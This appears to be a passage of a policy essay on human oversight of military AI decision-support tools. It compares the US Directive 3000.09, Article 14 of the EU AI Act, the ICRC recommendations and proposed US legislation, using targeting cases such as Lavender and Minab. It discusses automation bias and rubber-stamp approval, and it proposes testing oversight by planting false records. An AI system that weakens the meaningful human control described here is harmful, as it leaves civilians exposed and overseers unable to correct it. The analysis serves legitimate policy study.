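The part about AI comes from the Center's annual report, which The Intercept obtained before its release. The Center built a prototype assistant by adding its own guidance on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform that the Army uses. The Center and a company then tried the assistant in the Maven Smart System during an exercise of the 18th Airborne Corps. Staff who deal with civilian matters used it to check information about the civilian population and finished in 97 per cent less time. Three other Army corps asked for access. The report does not mention any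 use of the assistant at Central Command. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Cooper has praised AI for speeding up work in the Iran campaign, but his praise is not evidence that AI assesses danger to civilians there.

Hegseth's office told The Intercept that it expected to release the annual report in the summer of 2026. In a related project, the Center added a map layer about civilians to Maven, which one defence official said gave them a "better layer of protection".

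A saving of 97 per cent would cut a ten-hour check to 18 minutes. If the assistant is as accurate as the people it helps, one specialist could do far more checks, which would be valuable to a team of one. However, the Center gives no error rate, and a check that leaves things out is also faster. To test the assistant's accuracy, the Army could plant a few wrong records, such as a school listed as a barracks, have some staff assess a town with the assistant and others without it, and compare how many of the errors each group finds. The Center, which has lost more than three-quarters of its staff, would also have to update the assistant's guidance as new investigations reveal new mistakes.

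## Rules that require human oversight

The Pentagon's Center of Excellence survived the cuts of 2025 because federal law requires one, while much of the work based only on policy ended. Rules on human oversight of AI also differ in how binding they are. It helps to compare them by which systems they cover, what the person must be able to do, who checks compliance, and what happens if someone breaks them.

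The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, covers human oversight. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) makes non-binding recommendations. Of the three, only the ICRC's recommendations deal specifically with military decision support.

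### Which systems the rules cover

Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use. It excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and "systems that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

This probably does not cover the kind of software used in Gaza and Iran. Suppose a program proposes a building, an officer approves it, and a crew fires a guided missile at it. An operator selected the target, so the missile is at most semi-autonomous. The program does not fire anything, so the department could treat it as not being a weapon. The classification is the same whether the officer studied the building for a day or glanced at a score.

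Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan strikes and propose them to commanders. It also questions how broad a "specific target group" can be. For example, a commander might send a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby. If they may, the commander has approved attacks on tanks without anyone having checked their new surroundings, which could include a village.

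*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, proposes a wider definition that would include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, and that people apply the definition only to drones and munitions out of habit. The wider definition would still leave out software whose recommendations people approve without checking. Lavender, as the Israeli officers describe it, would fall outside because an officer spent 20 seconds approving each name.

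Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control and hiring. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A face-recognition program may therefore fall under Article 14 when police use it to find a suspect, but not when an army uses it to find a target. If the police or a humanitarian project in the EU later use an army's program, the exclusion no longer applies.

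The ICRC argues that existing law covers some decision-support software. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, states must review whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare would break the law. The ICRC considers software that influences how an army uses its weapons part of a method of warfare. An army could reply that its program is only a database, as Israel says of Lavender, and does not need legal review. The ICRC therefore also asks states to review all AI that supports decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

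The table applies the three sets of rules to four situations, assuming in each case that the country concerned follows them.

| Situation | US directive | EU AI Act | ICRC recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires at a missile | Covered, but exempt from senior review | Excluded as military | Separate proposals on autonomous weapons |
| An officer approves a building that software proposed | Probably covers the missile; unclear for the software | Excluded as military | Cover the software |
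| Software recommends whom an army should detain | Not covered, since there is no weapon | Excluded as military | Cover the software |
| Police identify a suspect by face recognition | Not covered | Covered as high-risk | Not covered outside armed conflict |

### What the person must be able to do

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither the directive nor any other agreed text defines "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the United Nations that the term is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clarify the term. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that experts thought the revision helped mainly by clarifying the procedure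 and added no major new limits.

A flexible standard makes sense because a crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, while staff planning an attack on a warehouse may have weeks. But the commander who decides how much judgement is appropriate may also be the one asking for more targets. After a bad strike, an investigator would also struggle to prove that 20 seconds of review was too short, because the standard sets no minimum time.

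Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. That requirement addresses the mistake behind the second Patriot shootdown, when the tactical director readied the launchers without realising the system would then fire.

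Article 14 of the AI Act has a longer list of requirements. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness is a modest aim, though, since the robot's warning in the simulated drone mission was ineffective. A provider might satisfy the wording by putting a warning in the manual. Testing whether overseers catch planted errors would give much better evidence that oversight works, but Article 14 does not specifically require it.

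The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with the repeated reviews at Minab, the second check adds little if both people rely on the same poor evidence, such as two blurred photographs. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match there can lead to arrest or deportation.

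The ICRC starts from a general principle, which ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* puts briefly: AI should support human decision-making and should not impair or replace it. Its submission then turns this into recommendations for developers and armed forces:

- The display should not overwhelm users, and should let them challenge the output. It should show how much weight the software gave to each set of data and how current the data are.
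- The data should represent the civilians in the area, including where they live and how they move, broken down by sex, age and disability where feasible.
- Testers should simulate civilians as well as a deceptive enemy, and check whether users rely on the software too much. They should test again whenever the intended use changes or reviews of real operations reveal disappointing results.
- Before deciding how to use a tool, an army should ask whether to use it at all. It must never connect one to the command of nuclear weapons, or let one feed targets directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

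The ICRC's advice to show how current the data are would have been directly relevant at Minab, as would its advice to search open online sources for civilians and civilian buildings when fighting in towns.

The recommendations also cover detention, which has had less attention than targeting. Armies may use AI to help decide whom to detain and for how long. The ICRC wants guards and officials to stay in direct contact with detainees, because people notice things in person that the data leave out. For example, an officer who meets a man marked as a fighter may discover that the man is ill or has been misidentified.

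### Who checks, and what follows a breach

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to the algorithm, the targets or the surroundings requires new approval. Such a rule could have forced a new review of the software in the earlier example when it moved from the plain to the hills. But the rule applies only to autonomous weapons, and that software only labelled buildings for people to check.

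The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon from senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons. Another exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. This exemption would include a Patriot battery used as in 2003, although the ordinary testing requirements still apply. It makes sense to let such systems react quickly, but they have a record of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

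Outsiders cannot easily find out how the reviews work. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department can also waive the review. A legislative provision collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project, is meant to ensure that Congress is told of any waiver within 30 days, along with the reason and expected duration. The directive sets out no penalties. A commander who attacks unlawfully can be prosecuted under military law, but an office that buys a poorly designed system has broken only a policy, which the department can rewrite.

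In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* was still urging the Pentagon to use the update to solve a harder problem than definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text.

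The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also orders a separate policy on AI in all national security systems, which could cover decision support even if the directive does not. It requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor the system's operation and outcomes and correct it. For targeting software, these outcomes include civilian deaths, which are harder to monitor now that the Pentagon has cut its civilian-harm staff.

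Congress may put firmer requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee completed on 10 June. The bill keeps the phrase about appropriate judgement but would require that people be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select a target. The military would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and assess whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills, as automation did for Patriot crews.

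The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The office that would judge whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon, but it includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress.

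The EU has stronger means of enforcement. National authorities supervise the Act, and a company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification.

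No international body has comparable powers over military AI. In resolution 79/239, from December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect views on its risks and benefits. The ICRC's submission was one reply. Such a resolution shows which ideas have support, but governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons that bans those whose effects a user cannot predict and those that target people, and limits where, for how long and against what an army may use the rest. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that countries still disagreed about definitions. Even a successful treaty might do little to regulate decision-support systems, because a person approves each attack when using them. The ICRC has also asked governments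 to discuss particular uses of AI, beginning with the most dangerous. That could get them to discuss targeting software sooner than a general debate about autonomy would.

### Britain and its allies

Britain relies on policy too. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is about as flexible as the American one. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set out plans for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

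Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's plans on the grounds of human control and risk to civilians, and says the defence ministry fails to record civilian harm. The criticism about records may be the most useful, because without them Britain could not tell whether a faster system harmed more or fewer civilians.

Differently worded policies can cause confusion in a coalition about who must check a target. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's partners. Suppose American software proposes a target, an American officer approves it, and a British aircrew carries out the attack. The crew may assume that headquarters has made the necessary judgement, while headquarters assumes that the crew will make a final check. Both could be following their own country's policy. The allies would need to agree before the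 operation on who checks what, and to pass on the evidence along with the approval.

### Conditions set by a supplier

Companies can also set limits on military AI through their contracts. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use.

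The disputed safeguard would have made little difference to most of the strikes discussed so far. It concerned weapons that attack without human approval, while the Pentagon reportedly used Claude within Maven to help with targets that people approved. A contract could require more, such as a check against fresh evidence before each strike. But a supplier would struggle to check whether a military customer complied, since most of the relevant records are secret.

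CSIS wants the government to own the software that coordinates weapons, partly so that its use does not depend on a company's chief executive. This concern is reasonable in a democracy, because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs a supplier. But the developers of a model may know best which tasks it does badly. If they could never refuse a use they considered unsafe, the military would lose one of the few checks from outside its chain of command.

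### Is formal approval enough?

None of these rules specifies how much thought a person must give a decision to satisfy the law. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the common assumption that decision support is benign because it merely adds to human judgement. Drawing on the reported Israeli systems, they argue that such software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets. This, they say, can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences, even though a person still gives approval.

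An officer can approve an attack without making the proportionality judgment the law requires. Suppose software estimates that attacks on two junior fighters would each kill ten civilians, and the army's policy allows up to 15 civilian deaths for any junior fighter. One fighter is about to lead a rocket crew to its launch site, and the other guards an empty storeroom. An officer who only compares the estimate with the limit will approve both attacks, and both files will record that approval. But nobody will have weighed the ten expected deaths against the military advantage of each attack, which is far smaller for the storeroom guard.

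People set the limit of 15, so the software is only partly to blame, and a staff using paper forms could also fall into the habit of just comparing two numbers. But a staff with three targets a day can discuss each one, while a staff given 300 by software may have no other way to get through them than comparing the numbers.

Defenders of the current approach reply that the law already forbids this. A commander must judge proportionality whatever tool supplies the estimate. The ICRC partly agrees, since it considers the people using a system, not the system itself, responsible for complying with the law. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders distinguish AI that supports the steps leading to an attack from AI that controls them. The White House memorandum likewise keeps commanders accountable at every level. On this view, a new rule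 about "meaningful" judgement would add another vague word to an existing duty.

Strict limits could also lead to deaths. The memorandum gives precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians" as one reason to use AI, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed tools could help by tracking where civilians are or by informing the choice of weapon. A rule that slowed every use of AI would slow these too. If the law required one person to spend 30 minutes on each targeting decision, the 20-person staff that the US Army hopes will make 1,000 decisions an hour could make only 40. Some of the other 960 would have been decisions not to attack, and others might have stopped a rocket crew before it fired at a town.

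This is a strong argument against setting a single minimum time for every case. It is a weaker argument against requiring evidence, because the gains for civilians are mostly predictions, which an army can test.

A more basic weakness of relying on command responsibility is that it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Under this doctrine, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. An analyst who honestly believes an outdated record may not have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. The state may still be responsible for an unlawful attack, and military law may punish neglect of duty, but both require someone to establish what went wrong. The Minab case shows that this becomes harder as more people and programs contribute to a decision.

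Michael Horowitz co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments and, as a Pentagon official, had the task of updating the directive in 2022. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he is fairly relaxed about another revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he also sees an opportunity for Congress to ensure human judgement in attacks. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand is more worried and says lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz is probably right that commanders dislike unreliable weapons. But the record that led to the missile's use at Minab was unreliable, even though the missile itself seems to have worked perfectly.

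A rule could keep the flexibility that defenders want by having each command decide in advance how much review each type of attack needs and write down why. A battery defending itself against missiles might allow a few seconds, while a staff planning to strike a building might require a recent image, a search for schools and clinics, and a written judgement on proportionality. Inspectors could then check whether the command had done the review it set. The Senate draft would preserve the software's data and logic for selecting a target, but inspectors would also need a record of what the officer looked at before approving it.
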